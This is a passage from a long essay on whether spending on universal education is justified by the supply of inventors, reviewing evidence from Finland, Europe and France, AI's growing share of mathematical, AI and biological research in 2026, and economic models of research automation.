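Aghion and colleagues compared people born in 1956–60, who all went through the old system, with people born in 1966–70, who all went through the new one. Inventing became more common, and the increase was largest among children from middle-income families. The effect of a parent's degree also seemed to weaken. The estimate based on both parents' distance from a university fell from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3, and the estimate based on the mother's distance alone fell from 10 points to about 1.

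Aghion and colleagues conclude that the reform reduced the number of lost inventors, but their estimates don't support that conclusion. The fall from 4.5 to 3.3 is well within the margin of error. The fall from 10 to 1 is harder to attribute to chance, but both of those estimates are very imprecise. The simple association between having a parent with a degree and becoming an inventor rose from 1.5 points to 2.2. The reform also added more maths and science to the primary curriculum, so even a real gain might have come from what children learned rather than from keeping them together. Aghion and colleagues call the analysis a first step.

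The safest conclusion is that inventing did not suffer after Finland stopped selecting children at age 11. That counts against the view that early selection is essential to a supply of inventors.

### Fairer schooling across Europe

In July 2026 *Nature* published a much wider comparison by Sarah McNamara, Guido Neidhöfer and Patrick Lehnert. It covers educational mobility in 225 European regions over forty years, according to Turkish-German University's *Guido Neidhöfer's Research Published in Prestigious Scientific Journal Nature* (2026). Mobility is high where people's schooling depends little on their parents'.

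Mobility is measured by generation but patent applications are counted by year, which makes them hard to compare. *Educational Opportunity across Europe and why it Matters for Innovation* (McNamara, Neidhöfer and Lehnert, 2026) therefore converts mobility into a yearly figure for each region. It measures mobility for people born between 1940 and 1999 and gives more weight to the generations who were at the most active ages for inventing or working in a given year. It then compares this figure with patent applications, controlling for average education, local economic growth (estimated from satellite images), year and country.

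When a more mobile generation reached working age, patent applications were about 11% higher. The two institutions behind the research describe this differently. In *Educational Mobility Promotes Innovation*, from ZEW, the Mannheim economics institute where two of the researchers work, McNamara says mobility "is associated with" the increase. In the University of Zurich's *Educational Mobility Fuels Innovation*, she says it "leads to" the increase.

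"Associated with" is the better description. Two regions of the same country can differ in many ways that those adjustments don't capture. A region with a large engineering firm, for example, might have both more patents and better prospects for the children of its manual workers. McNamara and her co-authors say that universities, firms and institutions matter too. People also quote the 11% without saying how much more mobile the generation has to be, so it can't be used to work out what a given reform would achieve.

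Even if the whole 11% were causal, it would not settle premise 3. The comparison controls for average education, so what remains is how evenly education is spread across families of different backgrounds. A region could spread it more evenly by improving every school, or by running a talent search that finds clever children in poor families and pays for them to go to university.

History suggests that universal schooling is an effective way to raise mobility. In *How education transformed opportunity in America*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2026) reports that the spread of public education greatly increased mobility in the United States. Research cited by Aghion and colleagues found that Finland's comprehensive schools weakened the link between parents' and children's incomes by 23%. But mobility rose most where the barriers had been broad, and the European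 study likewise found the largest gains in the regions with the least mobility.

### France's knowledge elite

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from eighteenth-century France. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) studied whether the industrial revolution depended on the education of ordinary workers or on the upper tail, the small group with the most knowledge. They measured the upper tail using a publisher's list of subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a compendium of science and crafts, and ordinary education using the share of men who could sign their own wedding certificates.

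Of the 193 cities in their data, 85 had subscribers. Between 1750 and 1850, those cities grew by about 67% on average, and the others by about 30%. Larger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, but among cities of similar size in the same part of the country, those with subscribers still grew considerably faster. In the fifty years before 1750, when there was less new technology to adopt, the difference in growth was small enough to be due to chance. More literate areas, by contrast, were richer but did not grow faster.

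Squicciarini and Voigtländer also looked at an 1840s survey of some 14,000 French firms. Firms were more productive in areas with many subscribers, but only in industries where technology was changing quickly. This fits the idea that a few well-read people kept up with new machines and put them to use. Money alone doesn't seem to have been enough, since places with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers.

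This is good evidence that advanced knowledge mattered more to early industrial growth than basic literacy did. It is much weaker evidence for a talent search, because nobody had selected the subscribers for their ability. They came mostly from the progressive nobility and bourgeoisie, and the data can't show how many peasants would have joined them with the same education. One would also expect a knowledge elite drawn from the well-off in a country that was losing most of its potential inventors.

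The literacy result is also narrower than it looks. Squicciarini and Voigtländer test whether places that started out more literate later grew faster. They note that expanding schooling would still raise incomes, and premise 3 is about expansion. Their literacy figures are for whole departments, France's large districts, while their subscription figures are for individual cities, so any effect of literacy on a city's growth would be harder to detect.

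The French and American findings are compatible. Being able to sign one's name did little for growth in France, and laws that required only five years of school had no effect on patents in America. The gains came with more advanced education, which leaves open who should get it.

Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2025) argue in *Tapping into Talent* that adding university places can lower the average talent of students if talented but poor people still can't afford to attend. Suppose a university has already admitted the hundred ablest applicants from families who can pay. If it adds fifty places but no grants, it has to fill them with the next fifty from the same families, while abler people from poorer families stay away. With grants, the same fifty places could raise the average.

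Graduates may also choose careers that produce few inventions. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2020), in *Scientific Education and Innovation*, studied an Italian reform that opened university science and engineering courses to students from technical schools. Some of the higher achievers used their degrees to enter careers that involved little patenting. They and their employers may have been better off, but only inventions count toward the instrumental case.

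### Whether anyone can spot talent early enough

Defenders of universal provision can fairly reply that a talent search finds only what a child is already able to show. A girl who is often ill, or who has never learned to read, will do badly on most tests however gifted she is, so the scout will pass her over. On this view, a talent search can't replace universal provision because it needs healthy, schooled children to search among.

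Some genetic evidence fits the reply. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. If poverty keeps able children out of school, differences in schooling will largely reflect family circumstances, and they should reflect genes more as such obstacles fall. *Heritability of education rises with intergenerational mobility* finds the pattern in its title in a comparison of ten rich countries, using people born between the 1940s and the 1980s. This is only a correlation, and years of schooling are very different from invention. But it suggests that a scout would learn less about children's potential from how far they got in school if their society had little mobility.

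Measured ability is also partly a product of upbringing. Aghion and colleagues cite Swedish research in which extra schooling for mothers improved their sons' cognitive skills and health. The New York maths scores explained more of the income gap among older children, but that doesn't establish when a scout should test. A later test may be more accurate, or it may only reflect more of the harm done by a poor start.

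Some tests depend less on school. The Finnish army's test includes pattern puzzles with a missing piece, and research that Aghion and colleagues cite found that comprehensive schooling had no effect on scores in that part, though it raised verbal scores. Men at the very top of the scale on these puzzles were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle, so the puzzles could be very useful for finding talent.

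But the scout would still miss most inventors. If the top-scoring 1% of men are six times as likely to invent as men in the middle, they can supply at most 6% of inventors, because men in the middle are no likelier to invent than the average man. At least 94% would come from the other 99% of men. Selecting more people would include more of these inventors, but it would cost more and look more like universal provision. The 6% figure counts all inventors equally. The scout would capture a larger share of the value of inventions if the most valuable ones came disproportionately from the top scorers.

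The American and Finnish studies differ on how widely to invest. Bell and colleagues saw little room to increase invention among poorer children who scored below the top tenth in maths. Once Aghion and colleagues had used distance to isolate cause, they found no sign that a parent's degree did more for sons in the top tenth of the puzzle scores than for other sons. Both findings could be right, because a maths test at eight and a puzzle test at about twenty measure different things, and the studies cover different places, New York and Finland.

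The Finnish conscripts had also grown up in a country with free schools, so their scores can't show whether the same puzzles would pick out future inventors among hungry six-year-olds. The reply matters most for children like these, and there is the least evidence about them. All the studies of invention here concern education. None measures how a vaccine, a clean water supply or a steady family income affects the number of inventors, so for health and security the reply rests on plausible reasoning about what a sick or frightened child can learn.

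### How much the argument supported before AI

Even when only people could do research, the instrumental case supported much less than investing in everyone. It gave a fairly strong reason to keep all children in decent schools into their teens, especially in places with few inventors, and a plausible reason to keep them healthy enough to learn. It also gave a reason to put universities within reach and to pay for students who could not afford to attend. Beyond school, though, the best results came from training a minority, and someone who cared only about progress would have wanted to choose that minority carefully.

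The case also depended on not knowing which children would become inventors. If a cheap, accurate test could have measured inventive promise at age six, there would have been much less instrumental reason to keep teaching the children who failed it, apart from what they might pass on to their own children.

The argument was much weaker for investing in adults. The Finnish findings extend it to people who will become parents, and someone might invent at forty if she could afford to retrain. But it never gave much reason to pay for a retired bus driver's new hip, and in a rich country a large part of spending on health and security goes to people like him.

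## How much of research AI does in late 2026

The argument so far depends on premise 4, that human inventors remain a scarce input to research. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of research on their own, though how much varied greatly by field.

### Mathematics

The change has gone furthest in mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is about operators, which are linear rules for moving the points of a space. When a globe turns, for example, points on its axis stay on the axis. A bounded operator is one that stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary space, must keep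 some smaller closed subspace within itself, apart from the single point zero. The proof shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator that keeps none.

An internal Claude model is credited with the argument, which Anthropic's researchers confirmed and presented more clearly, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The audit rebuilt the computer-readable version of the proof, which passed three separate proof-checking programs. It also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces rather than the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. A proof checker can't detect that the wrong statement was formalized, because it confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given.

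People contributed more to the work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November after working on the problem with Claude. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). His comment implies he kept up for part of the work, but it doesn't show how much of the proof was his.

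Claude had failed at the same problem only three months earlier. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased model to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it improved a bound on a related problem instead. The hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation, the zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line, and the model raised the proportion that mathematicians can prove to lie there. Its first responses were sceptical of the finding. It reached the result after what Anthropic calls "some encouraging prompts", so the human contribution included persuading the model to keep going.

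Other results came between July and October. Alpöge had already used Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture about polynomials (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian Magazine). In September, OpenAI's technology was key to a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow. In October, OpenAI released an internal model's results on open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

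Most of these problems were already famous. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis since 2000, so nobody needed good taste in problems to choose it. The results are therefore very strong evidence that AI can answer hard questions set by someone else, but weak evidence about whether it can come up with questions worth asking. The Mathematical Olympiad also tests the ability to answer hard questions set by someone else. This is a problem for the instrumental case, because Agarwal and Gaule's evidence of talent lost in poorer countries rests on Olympiad scores.

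### AI research

The companies that build AI systems have begun to publish figures on how much of that work the systems do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company now had an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covered how often its agents succeed at different kinds of task. (An agent is an AI model that can act on a computer, for example by writing and running code.)

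Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
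| OpenAI: delegated tasks of four to eight hours that agents finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: AI research work that Claude led | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The hours are the time a person would need. OpenAI's percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the 46% figure isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that the rise may partly reflect a change in what people assigned, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

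Research projects also contain many tasks. If a project needed three of these two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and success at one didn't affect the chance of success at the next, agents would complete all three unaided about one time in ten.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI describes people as "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

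Anthropic's 26% is closer to a share of all research, but Claude did much of the measuring. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind of task was. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous. A model could easily overrate its own contribution, but that bias would presumably have raised February's figure too, so it probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

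None of this shows that research itself is moving faster. The best evidence on that comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's estimate supports, because progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messier work.

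The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other labs are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Combined with the central estimate, that would mean AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

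By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of the lab's models, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the lab attributed that to more compute and investment in the organisation.

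In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results in mind. But both statements could be true. Research tends to get harder as ideas accumulate, so a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major source of the lab's progress without visibly accelerating it.

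DeepMind's figures also suggest that writing code was not the main thing holding it back. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks, meaning the tasks that limit the whole however well the others are done. It also says that compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, may become a more important constraint as others ease.

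### Biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. That comes to about 20,000 hours of agent time, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years of full-time employment.

A dispute followed over whose discovery it was. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and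 that its biology team cannot read them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

How much people guided the search matters more for premise 4 than who made the finding first. If people told the agents which databases to search and what sort of pattern would be interesting, those people had already done much of the scientific thinking, and the agents added persistence and speed. If the agents worked that out themselves, they did something closer to what a biologist does. The public evidence doesn't show which happened. A human team had reached much the same finding, so people could solve the problem, and the agents' advantage may have been mostly speed.

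As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Further database searches might suggest a function, but to confirm it someone has to make the enzymes, put them into cells and see what happens. This part of molecular biology can move only as fast as its experiments, and using AI to design them doesn't make cells grow faster. The delays in medicine are longer, since a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. AI can still help a great deal by choosing better experiments, so that fewer of them fail. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, which probably helps explain why AI has got further in mathematics.

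### What is left for people to do

Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share. This measure probably understates how much advice researchers take from agents, because it counts how much text the agents produce, and a decision to drop a project can take one sentence.

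In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models, they credited people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between them is a reason not to assume that people will always choose the ideas.

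Running experiments has changed faster where the experiments are software. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company also had much more compute. Several of its teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Longer tasks still needed supervision. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

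Checking research may take more work as AI produces more of it. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that relied on it, and it revised fourteen others. Alpöge's work with AI on the Riemann hypothesis produced more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician almost seven years to read at a hundred pages a day. Computer-checked proofs remove much of this work, because nobody has to read every line to know that a theorem is true.

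But people also want to know why a theorem is true. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that the journey to "a place of real understanding will be long and difficult." As machines prove more theorems, it will matter more whether that understanding counts as part of research or as something people pursue afterwards for its own sake.

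AI systems also do much of the checking of other AI systems. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent conversations a week for a closer look and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to people. It looks for dangerous behaviour, not mistaken science, but it shows how small the human share of checking can become.

OpenAI says that people still judge which results are worth following up and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's role seems to have been to give permission. Some decisions stay with people because machines make them badly, and others because companies want a person to be responsible. Only the first kind shows that human talent is scarce. A company could keep a person in charge of every release and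 still need very few people, since OpenAI's agents already run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

Research is partially automated in all three fields by the definitions used here. Mathematics comes closest to full automation, at least for problems that someone has already stated.

### Who uses AI to do research

AI tools could widen the range of people who do research. A student with no supervisor nearby can ask a model to explain a method or find the mistake in a proof. But the tools could also narrow that range if experienced researchers give agents the tasks that beginners used to learn from.

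The clearest figures on use come from inside OpenAI, where use varies widely even among colleagues. In October the median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. List prices indicate what an outsider would pay, not what OpenAI itself spends. At the median rate, 250 working days would cost an outsider $600,000 a year. Few university departments could pay that for one person, let alone for a doctoral student in a poor country.

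In a January report from OpenAI (2026), Kevin Weil, who leads the company's work on science, said more researchers were using advanced models to work on open problems and interpret data. OpenAI has since offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models. That should help people whose universities can't afford subscriptions, but the offer doesn't show who will use the models or what they will do with them. It also goes to people who are already researchers, so it could make research more equal among them without adding anyone new.

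The autumn's mathematical results are weak evidence of narrowing. Companies' unreleased models produced several of the biggest results, and the companies' employees are in the best position to use those models. The Jacobian conjecture is a partial exception, because Alpöge used a model that others could also use. But he was a professional mathematician with posts at Anthropic and Harvard, so the case doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same.

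There is also a hint of narrowing inside the labs. OpenAI asked 101 of its people what they would give up to keep three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. The question was hypothetical, and people may answer such questions carelessly. OpenAI was also still hiring, and new staff were one reason that the work it classified as safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

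None of these figures covers the years before people become researchers, when the lost inventors drop out. Chatbots might make up for some of the exposure to inventors that many children miss. But a ten-year-old who first used one in 2023 was thirteen in 2026, so it is too early to tell from patent records whether they have.

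## What human researchers are worth as machines take over research tasks

A child who started school in 2026 will probably not do any research before the mid-2040s. Premise 4, that human inventors remain a scarce input to research, therefore has to hold for decades to justify spending on her now. Measurements of today's AI can't settle whether it will, so economists have turned to models. Most of them imply that better machines make human researchers more valuable as long as research depends on tasks that only people can do. The effect reverses when those tasks run out.

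### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the most useful of these models for testing premise 4. (He is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones whose growth equations came earlier.) He treats research as many tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing up the results. People can do all of them and machines can do some. "Machines" here includes AI, microscopes, centrifuges and anything else a laboratory buys to do part of the work. For each task, a laboratory with a fixed budget uses people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

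Three numbers then determine how fast research goes:

- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do.
- C is the cost advantage of machines at those tasks. If C is 4, a dollar spent on machines gets four times as much done as a dollar spent on pay.
- θ (theta) is the strength of bottlenecks. It has nothing to do with the θ in the idea production function.

Bottlenecks can be understood as a way of averaging the outputs of different tasks, with θ determining the kind of average. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and one of them becomes a million times more productive. If θ were 1, the project's output would be the ordinary average, about half a million. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which stays just below 2. The lower θ is, the more the slowest task limits the project's output.

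In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. These estimates may not apply to AI, because they came from differences between the people on research teams, not from improvements in machines. As a check, Benjamin Jones points to his own field, economics. His computer can invert in a minute a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate.

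### What the labour share measures

The labour share of research spending is the fraction of a research budget that goes to people and not to machines. In Jones's model it is

labour share = 1 ÷ (1 + (γ ÷ (1−γ)) × C^(θ/(1−θ)))

When θ is −1, the last term is 1 ÷ √C. The table shows the share for several cases and how much progress a dollar buys compared with research that people do without machines.

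| Tasks that machines do (γ) | Machines' cost advantage (C) | Labour share | Progress per dollar (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 53% | 28 |
| 99% | 100 | 9% | 84 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 92% | 84 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 50% | 2,500 |

Between the first two rows, machines become 25 times as cost-effective and people get more of the money. For example, a laboratory might use a machine to sequence DNA and a technician to prepare the samples. If sequencing gets much cheaper, the laboratory soon has all the sequencing it can use and spends the savings on more technicians. In the next two rows, machines get no better, but they take over most of what people were doing, so there is less work left to pay people for.

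The labour share also measures how much faster research goes when researchers get better, which is what matters for the instrumental case. Jones derives the equivalent result for machines, and the one for people follows from the same growth equation. With θ at −1, the equation is

progress = k × budget ÷ (γ√m + (1−γ)√h)²

where m is the cost of getting a unit of work from a machine, h is the cost of getting it from a person, and k covers everything else, including how hard the field has become. C is h ÷ m.

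In the second row of the table, with h at 1 and m at 0.01, the sum in brackets is 0.05 for machines plus 0.50 for people, so people account for 91% of it. If every researcher becomes 1% more productive for the same pay, h falls by about 1% and √h by about 0.5%, so the sum falls by 0.45%. Squaring doubles the effect, and progress rises by 0.91%. The same steps give 0.67% in the first row and 0.09% in the fourth.

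Adding researchers helps in the same way as making them more productive. If a country brings in its lost inventors and the larger supply lowers researchers' pay, h also falls.

The percentages understate what people are worth when machines do much of the research, because a small percentage of very fast progress can be a large amount. Let one unit be the gain from making all researchers 1% better in a world without machines. With C at 100 and the budget fixed, the same improvement is worth 3 units when machines do half the tasks, 15 when they do 90% and 8 when they do 99%. It falls back to one unit only when machines do about 99.9% of tasks. So premise 4 can hold even with a great deal of automation.

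The labour share gives the value of a 1% improvement in people but not its cost, so we can't conclude from it alone that people are the best thing to spend money on. Within a few years, engineers can double what a machine does per dollar, while nobody knows how to double what a person does.

### How much faster research could go

The bottlenecks that keep people valuable also limit how much AI can speed up research. In American and OECD data, about two-thirds of research spending goes to people. Jones starts from that share, sets θ to −1, and supposes that machines become infinitely productive at every task they do.

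| Human research tasks that machines take over | Upper limit on the speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| A quarter | 4 times |
| Nine-tenths | 225 times |

Even the 2.25 figure is generous, because much of laboratories' non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments, which a smarter computer can't replace. If AI became infinitely good at half the work machines do and the rest stayed the same, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

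How many tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. Jones calls AI transformative if it brings a tenfold speed-up. However good machines were, they would have to take over roughly half of the tasks that people now do to reach that threshold. If they took over 80%, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as machines are now.

These figures are for the initial speed-up. In a field where each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth would then gradually fall, as it did in the example of America suddenly having four times as many inventors.

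The limits also differ by field. Jones expects that a superintelligent machine could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, but might have only a modest effect on drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experimental. This weakens Agarwal and Gaule's evidence of lost talent, because they studied only mathematicians. A gifted teenager in a country that has never sent a team to the Olympiad may still miss out on a career she would have loved, but the world probably loses less mathematics as a result than it would have in 2000.

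She might have used the same gift in another field, so the study still has some relevance. The American patent evidence should stay more relevant, because many of the inventors Bell and colleagues studied worked on things like amplifiers and medical devices, which somebody has to build and test.

### When machines take over a few more tasks every year

Automation is unlikely to arrive all at once. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which machines gradually take over more of the work of finding ideas. Matt Clancy explains the model with a simplified example in *What if we could automate invention?*

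Each step in technology takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before. If the number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, it doubles every century, and technology advances one step a century. Now suppose that every year machines also take over 2.3% of the tasks that people still do, and the people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones. The workforce on each remaining task then grows by 3% a year and doubles every 23 years, so technology advances one step every 23 years.

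Progress is faster than before but doesn't accelerate, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. Every task is essential, so the pace depends on how quickly people can finish theirs. Progress accelerates only if machines take over tasks faster or more people become inventors.

If machines do all the research, progress can speed up, because a richer economy can build more robots but doesn't automatically have more children. In Clancy's example, each step lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors, while the next step is only twice as hard, so each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If one step takes a century, the next takes twenty years, the one after that four years, and the next less than one.

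The example can also include lost inventors. Doubling the number of inventors once puts the world permanently one step ahead of where it would have been. If machines never take over any tasks, that step amounts to a lead of a century. With steady automation the step is the same size, but the lead is only 23 years, because the world would have reached that level sooner anyway.

The example also shows how much a decision about schooling depends on the speed of automation. Suppose, for illustration, that machines do half of all research tasks in 2026 and that C stays at 100. A child starting school now will be about thirty in 2050. If machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year, they will do 71% of all tasks by then, and the labour share in Benjamin Jones's model will be 80%. If they take over 10% a year, they will do 96%, and the labour share will be 29%. But if machines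 also become a hundred times cheaper relative to people, so that C reaches 10,000, the labour share in this faster case will be 81%.

Real economies have automated slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with existing machines still improving. They had to ask ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in which years, and they call this measurement "heroic".

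They then use the model to project growth, with automation spreading in research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, with income heading to infinity around 2060. The explosion comes only when machines take over the last human tasks. On either path, today's six-year-old could spend a good part of a research career on work that machines can't do. But AI may take over research faster than the computer industry automated. In about three months, Claude went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to helping a mathematician prove it.

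### Many people or a few

Even if human researchers were scarce and the world depended on them completely, it might need only a few thousand of them. Someone who cared only about progress would then look for the few thousand people best suited to the work.

In Benjamin Jones's model, the number of researchers a fixed budget can pay for at fixed wages is proportional to the labour share. With C at 100, a budget that pays for 100 researchers without machines pays for 91 when machines do half the tasks and 9 when they do 99%. Each of the nine contributes much more than each of the ninety-one did, because a dollar of research buys 25 times as much progress as it did then. Society would gain a lot by making sure the nine were the best available.

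Cheaper discoveries might persuade governments and firms to pay for more research, which would create more jobs. But to keep all ninety-one people employed, the research budget would have to grow about tenfold, from around 3% of the economy today to around 30%.

The model can't show what sort of people the remaining posts would need, because it assumes that all researchers are equally productive at every task. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That work needs few people, because any number of machines can act on the same good choice of hypothesis at once. If choosing the questions is the only work left for people, the money should go to those with exceptional judgment, and premise 3 becomes much harder to defend.

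Physical work is different because a technician preparing one sample can't prepare another at the same time, and a nurse running a trial in one hospital can't also work in the next. If physical tasks are the ones left to people, research needs large numbers of well-trained people, few of whom have to be geniuses. That would be a good instrumental reason to give a large part of the population a decent technical education, for as long as robots can't do the work.

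Machines may make research narrower, which is another reason to have many people choose the questions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that can either combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but pays well, or make safer improvements close to what they know. In the model, AI makes distant combinations easier at first. But it also helps rivals, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Once AI does enough of the research, firms can profit more by going back to small improvements.

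The evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. They also cite research suggesting that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew biologists towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

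If machines do concentrate on familiar topics, people with varied interests would help decide where else to look. Bell and colleagues found that what people invent depends a good deal on where they grew up and whom they knew, so inventors from a wider range of backgrounds would probably ask a wider range of questions. I think this is the most promising instrumental argument for investing in a wide range of people while research is only partly automated. But nobody has measured how large the benefit is, and a laboratory could also tell its machines to explore less familiar topics.

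### If machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines can eventually do all valuable work, including physical work, if they have enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. Some work, such as hospitality or live performance, might stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it, but science would not. If only people did science while compute multiplied everywhere else, the pace of discovery would limit growth across the whole economy, and it would be worth moving some of the compute into research.

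Once machines can do every research task, people and computers no longer depend on each other. Their contributions simply add up:

research effort = compute used for science + compute needed to replace the human scientists

Restrepo uses this effort in an idea production function like the one used earlier, but with the growth rate of compute in place of n, the growth rate of the number of researchers. Progress therefore depends on how fast compute grows, and it becomes explosive only if compute growth does. If 1−φ is 3 and compute grows by 30% a year, ideas grow by 10% a year, even if the population is shrinking.

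People still earn something, because compute isn't free. A scientist is worth the cost of the compute she saves a laboratory, and that cost is the ceiling on her wage. If technology makes each unit of compute more productive, the ceiling can rise in real terms. But total income grows even faster, and labour's share of it tends to zero.

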